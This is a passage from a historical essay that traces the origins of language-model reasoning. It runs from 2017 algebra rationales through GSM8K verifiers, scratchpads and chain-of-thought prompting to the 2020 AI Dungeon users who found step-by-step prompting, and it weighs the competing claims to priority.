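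In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues also criticized AQuA, saying that many of its problems followed the same templates and that its written solutions had poor quality control. They added that about 30% of MathQA's data had inconsistencies, and built GSM8K as a cleaner successor. Bad rationales were a particular problem for the 2017 network because it learned its programs by reproducing the rationales token for token.

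### The claim for May 2017

May 2017 is a good date for the origin of written intermediate steps in natural language, if an idea dates from its first working demonstration. Wei and colleagues, the researchers best placed to dispute this, wrote that Ling and colleagues "pioneer the idea" of using natural-language rationales to solve mathematical word problems through intermediate steps.

Denny Zhou, one of Wei's co-authors, also credits the 2017 paper in two lectures, both titled *LLM Reasoning*. Zhou (2024) attributes to it the key idea of deriving the answer "through a series of small steps". Zhou (2025) defines reasoning in language models as the intermediate tokens between input and output, and cites the same paper first. Wei and Zhou both had some interest in dating the idea to their own work, so their decision to credit an earlier paper carries weight.

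It is less clear that anyone in 2017 saw this as a general method. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues, including Phil Blunsom, who had co-written the AQuA paper, described the AQuA setup as specific to mathematics and hard to transfer to other kinds of language understanding.

The most serious objection is that the network learned by imitating human solutions. In his 2025 lecture, Zhou cites Ling, Cobbe and Nye as examples of this kind of training, which he says "does not generalize well", and contrasts it with reinforcement learning on solutions the model generated itself. On this view, the 2017 paper is an early example of the approach that reasoning models replaced.

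The hidden programs are a partial exception, because no human wrote them. The system searched for programs and trained on the ones that worked, which resembles later methods that keep a model's successful attempts. But a program worked only if it reproduced a human's text. A correct solution in different words would not have counted, so the network could not discover a better way to explain a problem than the one in its training data.

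Another weakness is that the model was limited to 22 built-in operations, which the researchers chose in advance to suit exam mathematics. A model that reasons in ordinary text is not limited to a fixed set of operations.

AQuA remained hard for years, so the weak results matter less than they seem to. In 2022, Wei and colleagues gave the best previous score as 37.9%, no higher than MathQA's in 2019. They then showed four worked AQuA solutions to PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and it scored 35.8%, slightly below the small LSTM from 2017. Codex, an OpenAI model, scored 45.3%. The biggest change by then was how much the models could do without special training. The LSTM had needed about 100,000 algebra problems and could do nothing else, whereas PaLM needed four examples and could use the same parameters for many other tasks.

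## Late 2021: verifiers for grade-school mathematics, and scratchpads

By 2021, a large language model could learn from far fewer worked solutions than the 2017 network had needed, and two groups returned to written steps. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published their work on verifiers on 27 October. Their models wrote plausible solutions that were often wrong, so the researchers trained a second model to judge the solutions. Nye and colleagues at Google published the scratchpad on 30 November and did not cite the OpenAI paper. Their models could hardly do long calculations at all, so the researchers taught the models to write down each step.

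### A cleaner set of word problems

Cobbe and colleagues wanted better problems than AQuA offered. Their dataset, GSM8K, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems with written solutions, roughly 7,500 of them for training. Freelancers wrote the first thousand, and the data-labelling company Surge AI helped collect the rest. Writers could start from questions drafted by GPT-3, but the researchers told them not to reuse settings or templates. The researchers also measured how similar the problems were and used this to warn writers who did. Other workers then solved every problem, and the researchers fixed or dropped any that produced different answers. In a final check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed about 1.7% of the problems.

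In one problem, a kennel has three German shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kilograms, and the question is how much food they need for a week. The steps in the written solution are 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day for the German shepherds, 2 × 3 = 6 for the bulldogs, 15 + 6 = 21 for all five dogs, and 21 × 7 = 147 kilograms for the week.

The researchers took existing GPT-3 models and trained them further on these solutions, a process called fine-tuning. The training solutions marked each calculation in a special format, and whenever a model wrote a calculation in that format, a calculator filled in the result. The model therefore had to choose the right calculation but not carry it out, much as the 2017 network could call on built-in operations.

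A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems this way. When the researchers trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%. The drop reflects the loss of both the written solution and the calculator, because a model that writes no calculations cannot use the calculator.

Even with steps and a calculator, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, solved only about a third of the problems. A model that writes one token at a time has no built-in way to go back, so a single early mistake usually spoils the solution. But if the same model tries again with some randomness in its choice of tokens, it will write a different solution. One of its attempts may be right, though it is difficult to know which.

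### Writing a hundred solutions and choosing one

The verifier was Cobbe and colleagues' answer to this. They built the system in five steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, for two passes through the training problems. With more training, its solutions became less varied, which is a drawback if the plan is to write many and choose among them.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem.
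3. Label each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one.
4. Train the verifier, a second language model that usually starts as a copy of the generator, to predict these labels.
5. For each new problem, have the generator write 100 solutions, and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

With 7,500 training problems, the third step produces about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone having to read them. But a solution with faulty reasoning counts as correct if it reaches the right number.

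The verifier gives a score after every token as well as at the end. Training reduces the squared difference between each score and the label, which is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. The score that minimises this error on average is a probability:

V(q, s₁ … sₜ) ≈ P(final answer is right | q, s₁ … sₜ),

where q is the problem and s₁ … sₜ are the first t tokens of the solution. A verifier that scored only complete solutions was more prone to overfitting, meaning that it learned peculiarities of its training examples that did not carry over to new ones.

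Cobbe and colleagues show how the verifier's scores change in a few hand-picked examples. In one, the score is uncertain at first and rises as a correct solution unfolds. In another, it falls after the generator writes that someone spent $64, when the correct total is $64 + $16 + $8 = $88. The verifier also gives a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, although that solution would have been labelled correct in training. It wrongly gives a high score to a solution that subtracts $400 from the price of the wrong jewel.

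On the kennel problem, the fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model answered 49 kilograms, because it did not account for there being three shepherds and multiplied the number of bulldogs by seven as if that number were the amount of food they ate. A system of the same size, with a verifier choosing from 100 attempts, answered 147.

Across the whole test, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. Cobbe and colleagues describe this gain as equivalent to making the model about 30 times larger. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *grade school math*, the largest model with a verifier scored 55% on a set of problems where a small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60%.

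The comparison with model size leaves out the computation used to produce each answer. If a generator and a verifier with 6 billion parameters each process 100 solutions, they do about as much computation as a model with 100 × (6 + 6) = 1,200 billion parameters writing one solution of the same length. The small system therefore used roughly seven times as much computation per answer as a 175-billion-parameter model writing one solution, in order to match a model that took much more computation to train. This is a clear case of test-time compute, but it was not adaptive, since the system wrote 100 solutions to every problem, however easy.

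Accuracy rose as the generator produced more solutions per problem, up to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which are more likely to turn up in a larger batch. Suppose one solution in 500 is wrong but gets a nearly perfect score. The chance of at least one such solution is 18% in a batch of 100 and 55% in a batch of 400, and a batch of 3,200 is almost certain to contain one. If the system always returns the highest-scoring solution, one of these can be enough to make its answer wrong.

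The danger is smaller if the system takes a vote among several highly ranked solutions instead of returning the top one. Voting worked best with three to five solutions when there were 100 samples, and with about 30 when there were 3,200.

### GSM8K today

Cobbe and colleagues also extended the trend in their fine-tuning results to estimate how large a model would have to be to solve 80% of GSM8K without a verifier. Their answer was 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3 model. They called the extrapolation naive, and it turned out to be wrong by a very wide margin.

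*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports that a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, about a millionth of the predicted size, scored 86% on a set of GSM8K questions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the base version of the larger of its two models, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 92.6% when given eight examples in its prompt. This was before the training that produces the model's reasoning modes.

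The 2021 estimate assumed that only the number of parameters would change, but later developers also changed the training data. DeepSeek trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, roughly 100 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Mathematics and code were among the core components of that data. The forecast's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether Cobbe and colleagues were right to use a verifier with the models they had.

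GSM8K is now too easy to distinguish between good models. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), five models scored between 92% and 100% on a sample of 50 questions, and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash got all 50 right. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) put the accuracy of leading models at about 95% and noted that some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K scores.

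When models score close to 100%, mistakes in the test start to matter. *KisMATH* (2025) examined 1,000 test problems on which OpenAI's o3 could disagree with the official answer, and found 11 wrong answers and nine ambiguous questions. This 2% is close to the rate Cobbe and colleagues estimated. Vendrow's group was stricter, discarding 26 of 300 problems and correcting the answer to one more, although they give the overall error rate as 5% elsewhere in the paper. One discarded problem starts with ten cattle stalls and later mentions "the twenty stalls". On the remaining 274 problems, o1-preview made two mistakes and DeepSeek-R1 made one.

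Another reason for caution is that the test problems may have been in the models' training data. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a statistical check for memorised text to four small open models and flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8K samples, depending on the model. The check flagged none when the researchers kept the problems but redefined the arithmetic operators, so the solutions were new. They conclude that some of GSM8K leaked into the models' training data.

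Memorisation probably does not explain most of the improvement, however. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* tested models on GSM1k, a new set of problems written to match GSM8K in difficulty and solution length. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, but many leading models showed little sign of overfitting to GSM8K. Even that drop is small compared with the rise in accuracy on GSM8K from about a third in 2021 to more than 90%.

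### Adding 29 and 57

Nye and colleagues started with an even simpler task than GSM8K. GPT-3 could add short numbers but struggled with more than three digits when it had only a few examples to go on. A schoolchild adds long numbers by working from right to left and writing down what to carry. The researchers turned this procedure into text and trained models to write it out before giving the sum. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad looks like this:

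| Line in the scratchpad | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The problem, with nothing carried yet |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1; the 2 and 5 are left |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so write 8 and carry 0 |
| 0 8 6 | Put the last carry in front |

Special markers open and close the scratchpad, and the model then writes the answer, 8 6. The spaces make each digit a separate token. On each line, the model adds only two digits and a carry, and it can use the digits it has already produced.

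The researchers fine-tuned models of between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Models with a scratchpad learned the task once they were large enough, while those trained to answer directly failed even at the largest size. On numbers with nine and ten digits, which had not appeared in training, the scratchpad models improved steadily as they got larger, while the direct models failed completely.

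The scratchpad could have helped for two reasons. Writing the steps gives the model more computation and a place to store results when it answers. The steps also give it more to learn from during training, because each example shows how to reach the sum as well as the sum itself. To separate these effects, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to use the scratchpad and trained them further to answer without it. These models did not do significantly better than models that had never been trained with a scratchpad. On addition, at least, most of the benefit depended on writing the steps while answering.

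### Polynomials and computer programs

The next task was to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. The model writes the value of each term in the scratchpad, giving −7, 7 and 5, then adds them to get 5. Nye and colleagues tested two methods, giving a 137-billion-parameter model four worked examples in its prompt and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems.

They also had the 137-billion-parameter model predict the output of short "synthetic" Python programs, which a computer had generated using only small whole numbers, simple loops and conditions. One program sets a counter to 2 and doubles its input each time the counter goes down, so 8 becomes 16 and then 32. In the scratchpad, the model writes a trace that lists each line of code as it is run and the value of each variable afterwards, until the program returns its result.

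| Task and method | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Synthetic Python, three examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Synthetic Python, fine-tuned | 20% | 41.5% |

The 26.5% depends on a change in the scoring. The researchers had planned to read the answer from a variable called "output" on the last line of the trace. With only three examples, the model kept using the variable's name inside the program, v0, so they accepted that instead. Under the original rule, the model would have scored about zero. The change seems reasonable, since the model was following the calculation and getting the label wrong, but the researchers made it after seeing the results, so this is the weakest of the four comparisons. The fine-tuned model learned the format and didn't need the change.

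Scratchpads at first did worse on real programs. Nye and colleagues used MBPP, a collection of 1,000 short programming problems with solutions written by people, and fine-tuned the model on 374 of them. A task was solved only if the model predicted the right output for all three of its inputs. By this measure, direct prediction solved 10.3% of the tasks and the scratchpad 5.1%. When each input was counted separately, the scratchpad was slightly ahead, with 24.6% against 22.0%. This suggests that the scratchpad model got some inputs right across many tasks but rarely got all three right for the same task.

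The scratchpad overtook direct prediction when the model was trained on more data. The researchers had the model write 80 candidate programs for each training task, ran them all in Python, and recorded the traces of those that did not crash. Programs that failed to solve their task were still useful, because their traces were still correct. This gave the researchers about 17,000 new programs. With these, the scratchpad's score rose from 5.1% to 17.3%, while direct prediction's score fell from 10.3% to 5.1%. Adding traces from hundreds of thousands of programs submitted to coding competitions and practice sites, plus about 9 million single lines of code, raised the scratchpad's score to 26.6%. The best model also reproduced almost 42% of the individual traces exactly.

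So the first result on real programs probably reflects a shortage of examples. A trace is much longer than an answer and must follow a strict format, and the model had only about 1,100 examples to learn from. The model was also limited to writing 512 tokens, and the researchers had to leave out more than half of the 500 test tasks because their traces would not fit.

Training the model on traces, to teach it to follow code step by step, also made it somewhat worse at writing code. Given 80 attempts at each MBPP task, the best scratchpad model could write a working program for 54% of the tasks, compared with 62% for the original model.

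### The link to adaptive computation time

The scratchpad paper is the best-documented connection between the 2016 work and later language models. Nye and colleagues cite Graves's ACT paper right after describing the limits of answering in one pass. They cite him again when discussing related work, along with PonderNet and the Universal Transformer. Dehghani and colleagues had tested the Universal Transformer on the same two kinds of task, learning an algorithm from examples and predicting what a program will do.

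In that discussion, Nye and colleagues say that a scratchpad gives a transformer adaptive computation time without any change to its architecture, and that it also supplies "supervision about how to use that additional computation". This supervision is the main difference from ACT. Nye and colleagues showed the model what each step should contain, while Graves's networks had to learn how to use their extra steps without such examples.

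The scratchpad also removes the part of ACT that caused the most trouble, the halting unit and the penalty for time. The model stops when it writes the marker that closes the scratchpad, which it learns to predict like any other token. However, this makes the scratchpad less adaptive than the borrowed phrase suggests. In the addition task, the training examples fix the number of lines according to the number of digits. The model learns to follow a procedure to its end, which does not require it to estimate how hard a problem is.

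When Nye and colleagues presented the work at a workshop in 2022, they gave another explanation in their summary. They wrote that a model with a scratchpad has to predict many more tokens but does better "because the individual prediction steps are easier". This is compatible with the explanation based on computation time, but it does not draw on Graves's work. It would apply equally to the rationales of Ling and colleagues, whose paper Nye and colleagues do not cite.

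Cobbe and colleagues cite Ling's 2017 work on algebra but not Graves. If citations are the guide, the verifier descends from Ling's work and the scratchpad from Graves's 2016 work on computation time. The citations don't support a single line of descent from Graves through Ling and Cobbe to Nye.

### Which of the two is closer to a reasoning model?

Cobbe and colleagues came closer to the training method used for reasoning models. They had a language model write its own solutions, checked only the final answers, and used the results as a training signal. They also showed that a system could become more accurate by computing more when it answered, and measured how much it improved. Both the training signal and the extra computation are central to reasoning models.

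The researchers used the correctness labels to train only the verifier. The generator, which wrote the solutions, learned only from human-written examples. A right answer therefore made the system more likely to choose similar solutions but no more likely to write them, so a problem that the generator could not solve in 100 attempts stayed unsolved.

The researchers had collected hundreds of thousands of labelled solutions but did not train the generator on the correct ones. In retrospect that looks like a small step, and it is roughly what Zelikman and colleagues did in *STaR* the following year. It may have seemed less attractive at the time because the verifier needed varied solutions to choose from, and extra training had already made the generator's solutions less varied.

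Ranking candidate solutions also had a precedent. *Generate & Rank*, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2021 and Cobbe and colleagues cite, trained a model to write and rank candidate formulas for word problems. The verifier paper's contribution was to do this with solutions in ordinary language, using much larger models, and to study how the gains grew with data and computation.

The scratchpad is closer to how a reasoning model answers, because a single model writes intermediate results and then uses them, without a calculator or a second model to choose among attempts. But the researchers decided what the steps should be. They designed the procedures for addition and polynomials, and for programs they chose the format and had Python produce the traces. This works only where somebody already knows a reliable method, so it could not have taught a model to work out its own.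 Nye and colleagues acknowledge that designing the steps by hand for every new task is not ideal.

In two of the scratchpad results, on polynomials and synthetic programs, the 137-billion-parameter model used a scratchpad after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training. This was two months before Wei and colleagues published their paper on chain-of-thought prompting, and the technique is the same except that the steps are formulas and program states instead of sentences. Dating the idea of prompted steps to January 2022 is therefore justified only if the later paper's use of sentences, or its wider range of tasks, matters enough to exclude the earlier results.

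In the scratchpad paper, Nye and colleagues also suggest a "clear next step" beyond their experiments. Models could learn to use the scratchpad through reinforcement learning, without worked examples. A model would earn a reward for a correct answer, with the reward shrinking as the scratchpad got longer. They hoped the skill would transfer, so that a model which had learned to add might use the same method on polynomials.

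This proposal is a recognisable outline of how developers later trained reasoning models, and it combines all three components that the 2021 experiments had only in part. Its penalty for length also has a modern counterpart. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek used different length penalties during reinforcement learning to produce reasoning modes that write more or less before answering. The proposed penalty also resembles the ponder cost in ACT, although Nye and colleagues do not make the comparison. If an idea dates from its first statement, the proposal is a stronger reason to date language-model reasoning to November 2021 than anything the paper demonstrated, although Nye and colleagues did not report trying it.

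## January 2022: chain-of-thought prompting, and its earlier discovery by GPT-3 users

In late 2021, Nye and colleagues found that a very large model could sometimes use a scratchpad after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Wei and colleagues, also at Google, relied on prompting alone. Their paper of 28 January 2022 replaced the formulas and program traces with ordinary sentences and called the technique chain-of-thought prompting. The paper is the latest of the five candidates for the origin of reasoning models, and OpenAI used its vocabulary to describe o1. But people playing a text adventure game had found much the same technique in July 2020, so the case for dating the origin to January 2022 depends on what the paper added.

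### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues wrote solutions to eight short problems and put them before each new question. In one problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. An ordinary prompt would then give only "The answer is 11". Theirs first explained that the 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

One of the new questions was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After ordinary examples, the model answered 27. After worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right.

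The researchers used the same eight examples for four sets of mathematical word problems, without first tuning the wording. They tested the model families LaMDA (up to 137 billion parameters), GPT-3 (up to 175 billion) and PaLM (up to 540 billion). They did not fine-tune any of the models, so the paper is about prompted rather than trained reasoning, and the examples got PaLM to use an ability it already had.

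On GSM8K, the grade-school problems from the verifier paper, the largest PaLM model scored 18% with ordinary examples and 57% with worked ones. The best earlier score was 55%, from GPT-3 with a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues had trained that system on about 7,500 problems and had it write many solutions to each question, whereas PaLM saw eight examples and wrote one solution. PaLM's result shows that a large enough model could do without the extra training. Because PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, the comparison doesn't show that prompting is better than a verifier.

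That record came a little later than the paper's usual date. According to a list of changes that Wei and colleagues added later, the first version had results only for LaMDA, the second added PaLM, and the third added GPT-3. Google did not describe PaLM publicly until April 2022. In the January version, LaMDA scored 14.3% on GSM8K, far below the verifier's score.

Chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models. They wrote fluent but illogical steps, and most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse than when they answered immediately. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters, a size that GPT-3 had already reached in 2020. Even the middle-sized PaLM model, with 62 billion parameters, made basic errors of understanding. Asked how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM model converted 4 feet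 to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

The gains also depended on the problem. Accuracy on GSM8K more than doubled for the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, but on problems that take a single step, writing out the reasoning made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

The technique also worked outside mathematics, where the scratchpad paper had not tried it. The StrategyQA test includes questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, where it helps to recall the pear's density first. PaLM scored 75.6% on it, and the previous best was 69.4%. PaLM also got 95.4% right when judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. On another test of everyday knowledge, the gain was minimal.

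The researchers also set two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The worked examples all used two-word names, but PaLM could also apply the procedure, less reliably, to names of three or four words. When the examples gave only the answers, it failed on the longer names.

### What it was about the steps that helped

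Wei and colleagues tried several variations to find out why worked examples helped. In one, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. This helped with one- and two-step problems but did little for GSM8K, where the hard part is often working out the equation.

In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, adding a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points. It also got the sum wrong, since the expression equals 9, which happens to be the correct total. When LaMDA wrote sentences instead, it calculated that Mike scored 4 × 1.25 = 5 points in the second half and 9 altogether.

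Another variation put the explanation after the answer, which removed the benefit. This counts against the idea that worked examples help only by activating relevant knowledge in the model. In a third variation, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps and did about as well as when it answered directly.

LaMDA solved only about one in seven GSM8K problems, but its correct answers were mostly well founded. The researchers also read 100 of its solutions. Of 50 that reached the right answer, 48 were logically and mathematically sound, and two were right by luck. Of 50 that reached a wrong answer, 23 were nearly right, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

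The improvement did not depend on one particular wording of the examples. Three of the researchers each wrote their own set of solutions, and all three sets worked much better than ordinary examples, as did solutions that crowdworkers had written for GSM8K.

One exception was a task that asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people had either flipped it or left it alone. Accuracy was 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's, against 50% without reasoning steps. Another exception was reversing a list of five items. Two of the researchers could not write a prompt that worked, but with a third researcher's prompt the model solved the task perfectly. Results therefore still depended partly on how well the prompt was written, and a user who wrote a poor one would not have known what the model could do.

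### "Let's think step by step"

In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, they added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then ran the model again with a short phrase to get the final answer.

"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" tested the prompt "Let's think step by step" on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The prompt raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The gains were similar in size with PaLM, which had not been fine-tuned this way, so the effect did not depend on that fine-tuning. Worked examples still did better than the single sentence, but they take longer to write.

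The sentence did not work for every task. In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, Akyürek and Akyürek (June 2022) tried two such prompts on whole-number addition, and neither worked. They tested Codex, OpenAI's programming model, on 100 pairs of numbers at each length.

They had more success with worked examples, but only on an unfamiliar version of the task. A digit-by-digit procedure did no better than ordinary examples when they wrote the numbers the usual way. When they put commas between the digits, ordinary examples failed completely and the procedure helped a great deal, especially when it stated each digit to write down and each one to carry. Telling the model to start from the rightmost column also made a difference, but telling it that it was "a perfect calculator" made little or none.

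Akyürek and Akyürek treated "scratchpad" and "chain of thought" as two names for one technique. People using it in mid-2022 apparently did not consider the difference between formulas and sentences important enough to make the chain-of-thought prompting of January 2022 a separate invention.

Others traced the technique to Kojima's paper instead. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described the new models as a specialised extension of chain-of-thought prompting. He called this the "think step by step" trick and wrote that the May 2022 paper had first introduced it. That is a fair date for the phrase, which may be all he meant, but Wei and colleagues had published chain-of-thought prompting four months earlier. Willison, who had followed these models closely, was dating the version that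 most users knew.

The same post contains better evidence for a January 2022 start than the shared vocabulary. Willison quotes Jason Wei, the chain-of-thought paper's lead author, and notes that Wei, by then a researcher at OpenAI, helped create o1, the first public reasoning model. The verifier paper has an equally direct link, because OpenAI also lists that paper's lead author, Karl Cobbe, as a contributor to o1. Wei's move to OpenAI does not show where o1's training method came from, since his 2022 paper contains no training method.

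### July 2020: asking a character to explain

OpenAI gave the first outside users access to GPT-3 in mid-2020. Many more people used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model continues the story. The game's strongest setting, Dragon, ran on GPT-3.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and early GPT-3 user, dates the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting to July 2020 in *NN Inner Monologue*. Users had noticed that GPT-3 got most multiplication problems wrong when they asked for the answer directly, but could often solve them if they set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step. *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a short retelling by Lara Translate, adds that the model explained the mathematics in the character's voice.

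Gwern also keeps a dated list of sources on his website, the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*. Its earliest examples with GPT-3 are three sets of anonymous posts on 4chan, an online message board. In one, players talk to Holo, a wolf goddess from a Japanese fantasy series. Another is a screenshot of arithmetic in a scenario based on the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. He lists all three before two posts from 17 July 2020 by a user called kleptid, one of which describes teaching GPT-3 to loop through possible answers and check each one.

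The trick spread beyond 4chan. The same list includes a 2020 post by a user called blixt, who found it helpful to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses, and a 2020 essay by Zach Robertson, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT-3 Directly*. Gwern also described the effect on his page about GPT-3, and he recalls that enthusiasts discussed it widely.

It may seem odd that a wolf goddess should be better at arithmetic than the model that plays her. Gwern suggests an explanation in two parts. The first is about errors. If a calculation has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the chance that it gets them all right is

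pⁿ.

If errors are independent, a five-step solution has a 59% chance of being entirely correct when each step has a 90% chance, and a 95% chance when each step has a 99% chance. Small improvements at each step therefore make a correct final answer much more likely, and writing the steps separately makes each one easier for the model. This is also consistent with chain-of-thought prompting not helping small models, which make too many errors per step.

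The second part is about the model's training text. People rarely show their working in ordinary writing, so a model trained to imitate that writing will usually go straight to an answer, even when it could do better by writing out the steps. A scene in which someone explains a sum makes the steps a natural continuation. On this view, the character mattered only because she made an explanation likely to follow. Wei's worked examples and Kojima's sentence have the same effect without a fictional scene.

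The first academic paper to recommend something close to this was *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell. They discussed ways to get a model to break a problem into parts before giving an answer. One of their prompts, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", is very close to the sentence Kojima used fifteen months later. For reasoning tasks, they gave illustrations and advice but did not test the prompt on a large set of problems.

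### What Google claimed

The story reached a wider audience in April 2026, when the journalist Alex Reisner published "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'" in The Atlantic. He argues that the AI industry is "just copying a trick" that gamers on 4chan invented in 2020.

The date in that claim holds up well, at least for prompting, but the word "copying" is harder to defend. Gwern writes that academic groups "rediscovered" the trick, and if they did so independently, they didn't copy it. o1 also works differently. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to notice its mistakes and try other approaches, and advised developers to leave room for about 25,000 tokens of reasoning. No prompt could have got GPT-3 to do that in 2020. Ling and colleagues had already trained a network to produce written solutions in 2017, before the game existed. The players found that a large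 model could produce them on request.

A more serious charge is that Google claimed to be first and later withdrew the claim. Virtual Uncle alleges in the blog post *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google’s Research Team Did* that the company "quietly revised the paper" after people pointed to the forum posts. The post quotes only three words of the supposedly softened wording, "first to demonstrate", without the sentence they came from. It also dates Robertson's essay to mid-2021, a year too late, and wrongly attributes the "think step by step" instruction to Wei's paper.

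The paper gives the accusation little support. In a version from later in 2022, Wei and colleagues describe their method as combining two existing ideas, training models on intermediate steps and prompting them with a few examples. They do not claim to be the first to prompt a model for steps. Their list of changes, which runs to the third version, covers new models, new test sets, further experiments and a longer discussion of related work, but does not mention a claim to priority. The list could easily omit a change of wording, so it doesn't settle the matter, but the accusation is unproven on this evidence.

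Wei and colleagues can still be faulted, more mildly, for understating earlier uses of prompting. They contrast their method with earlier work on reasoning in natural language, which they say required fine-tuning. That was true of the studies they cite, but GPT-3 users had been getting such reasoning by prompting alone for eighteen months, and the main text does not mention them. It cites Reynolds and McDonell only for the point that results vary with the choice of examples. It also groups the scratchpad with work on computer programs, which plays down the fact that Nye and colleagues had used prompts too.

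Of the predecessors to chain-of-thought prompting, the scratchpad has the clearest documented link to it. Maarten Bosma co-authored both papers, and Wei and colleagues thank several of his scratchpad co-authors for helpful discussions. No comparable record connects Wei's group to AI Dungeon. They may well have seen the posts, which were public and popular among people who used these models, but that is a guess.

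### Discovery or demonstration?

Whether July 2020 or January 2022 is the better date for prompted reasoning depends on how much evidence an idea needs before it counts.

| Date | Source | Prompt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI Dungeon players and early GPT-3 users | A character explains each step | Screenshots and posts |
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell | An instruction to split the problem into steps | Illustrations |
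| November 2021 | Nye and colleagues | A few scratchpads | Measured comparisons on two tasks |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues | A few worked solutions in sentences | Measured comparisons on many tasks |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues | One sentence | Measured comparisons on many tasks |

The players have a good claim to the discovery. They used the same kind of model as the later studies, saw that it did better when it wrote out its steps before answering, and said so publicly. Noticing the effect was a large part of the work, because nobody had predicted it from the design of GPT-3 and anyone with access to the game could easily reproduce it.

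The posts don't show how often the trick worked, because players are more likely to share a screenshot when a character in the game gets the sum right than when she gets it wrong. Suppose GPT-3 had a 10% chance of solving a problem whatever the prompt. If ten people tried it, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them had a success to post. The effect turned out to be real, but readers in 2020 could not have been sure of that from a handful of examples.

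Early GPT-3 users sometimes measured their results rather than only sharing anecdotes. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* includes a 2020 post by Brockman whose title gives a score of 69% on the development set of Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gets 50%.

Still, Wei and colleagues established things the players could not have. They compared prompts with and without steps on the same questions, and found that the steps had to come before the answer to help, made small models worse, and didn't help on easy problems. Gwern had noticed that GPT-2 lacked the ability, but only tests on a range of model sizes could show roughly at what size it appeared. Someone deciding in 2022 whether to build on the technique would have learned much more from the paper than from the posts.

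This argument for January 2022 also favours the scratchpad paper, which made such comparisons two months earlier. Wei and colleagues come first only if the demonstration also has to be broad.

It is reasonable to require evidence from a wide range of tasks. A method that works only on polynomials and Python code might be a curiosity, whereas one that also works on word problems, coin flips and sports questions plausibly reflects a general property of large models. But in January 2022 researchers showed the breadth of an effect that GPT-3 users had already found. July 2020 seems the better date for the start of prompted reasoning, although the evidence at the time was weak.

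### Prompting models that already reason

Step-by-step prompts have since become much less useful, because developers have trained models to reason step by step. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested these prompts on difficult science questions. Asking models without reasoning training to think step by step raised their average accuracy slightly but made their answers more variable. Some models got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the prompt. Reasoning models gained little or no accuracy from the prompt and took longer to respond.

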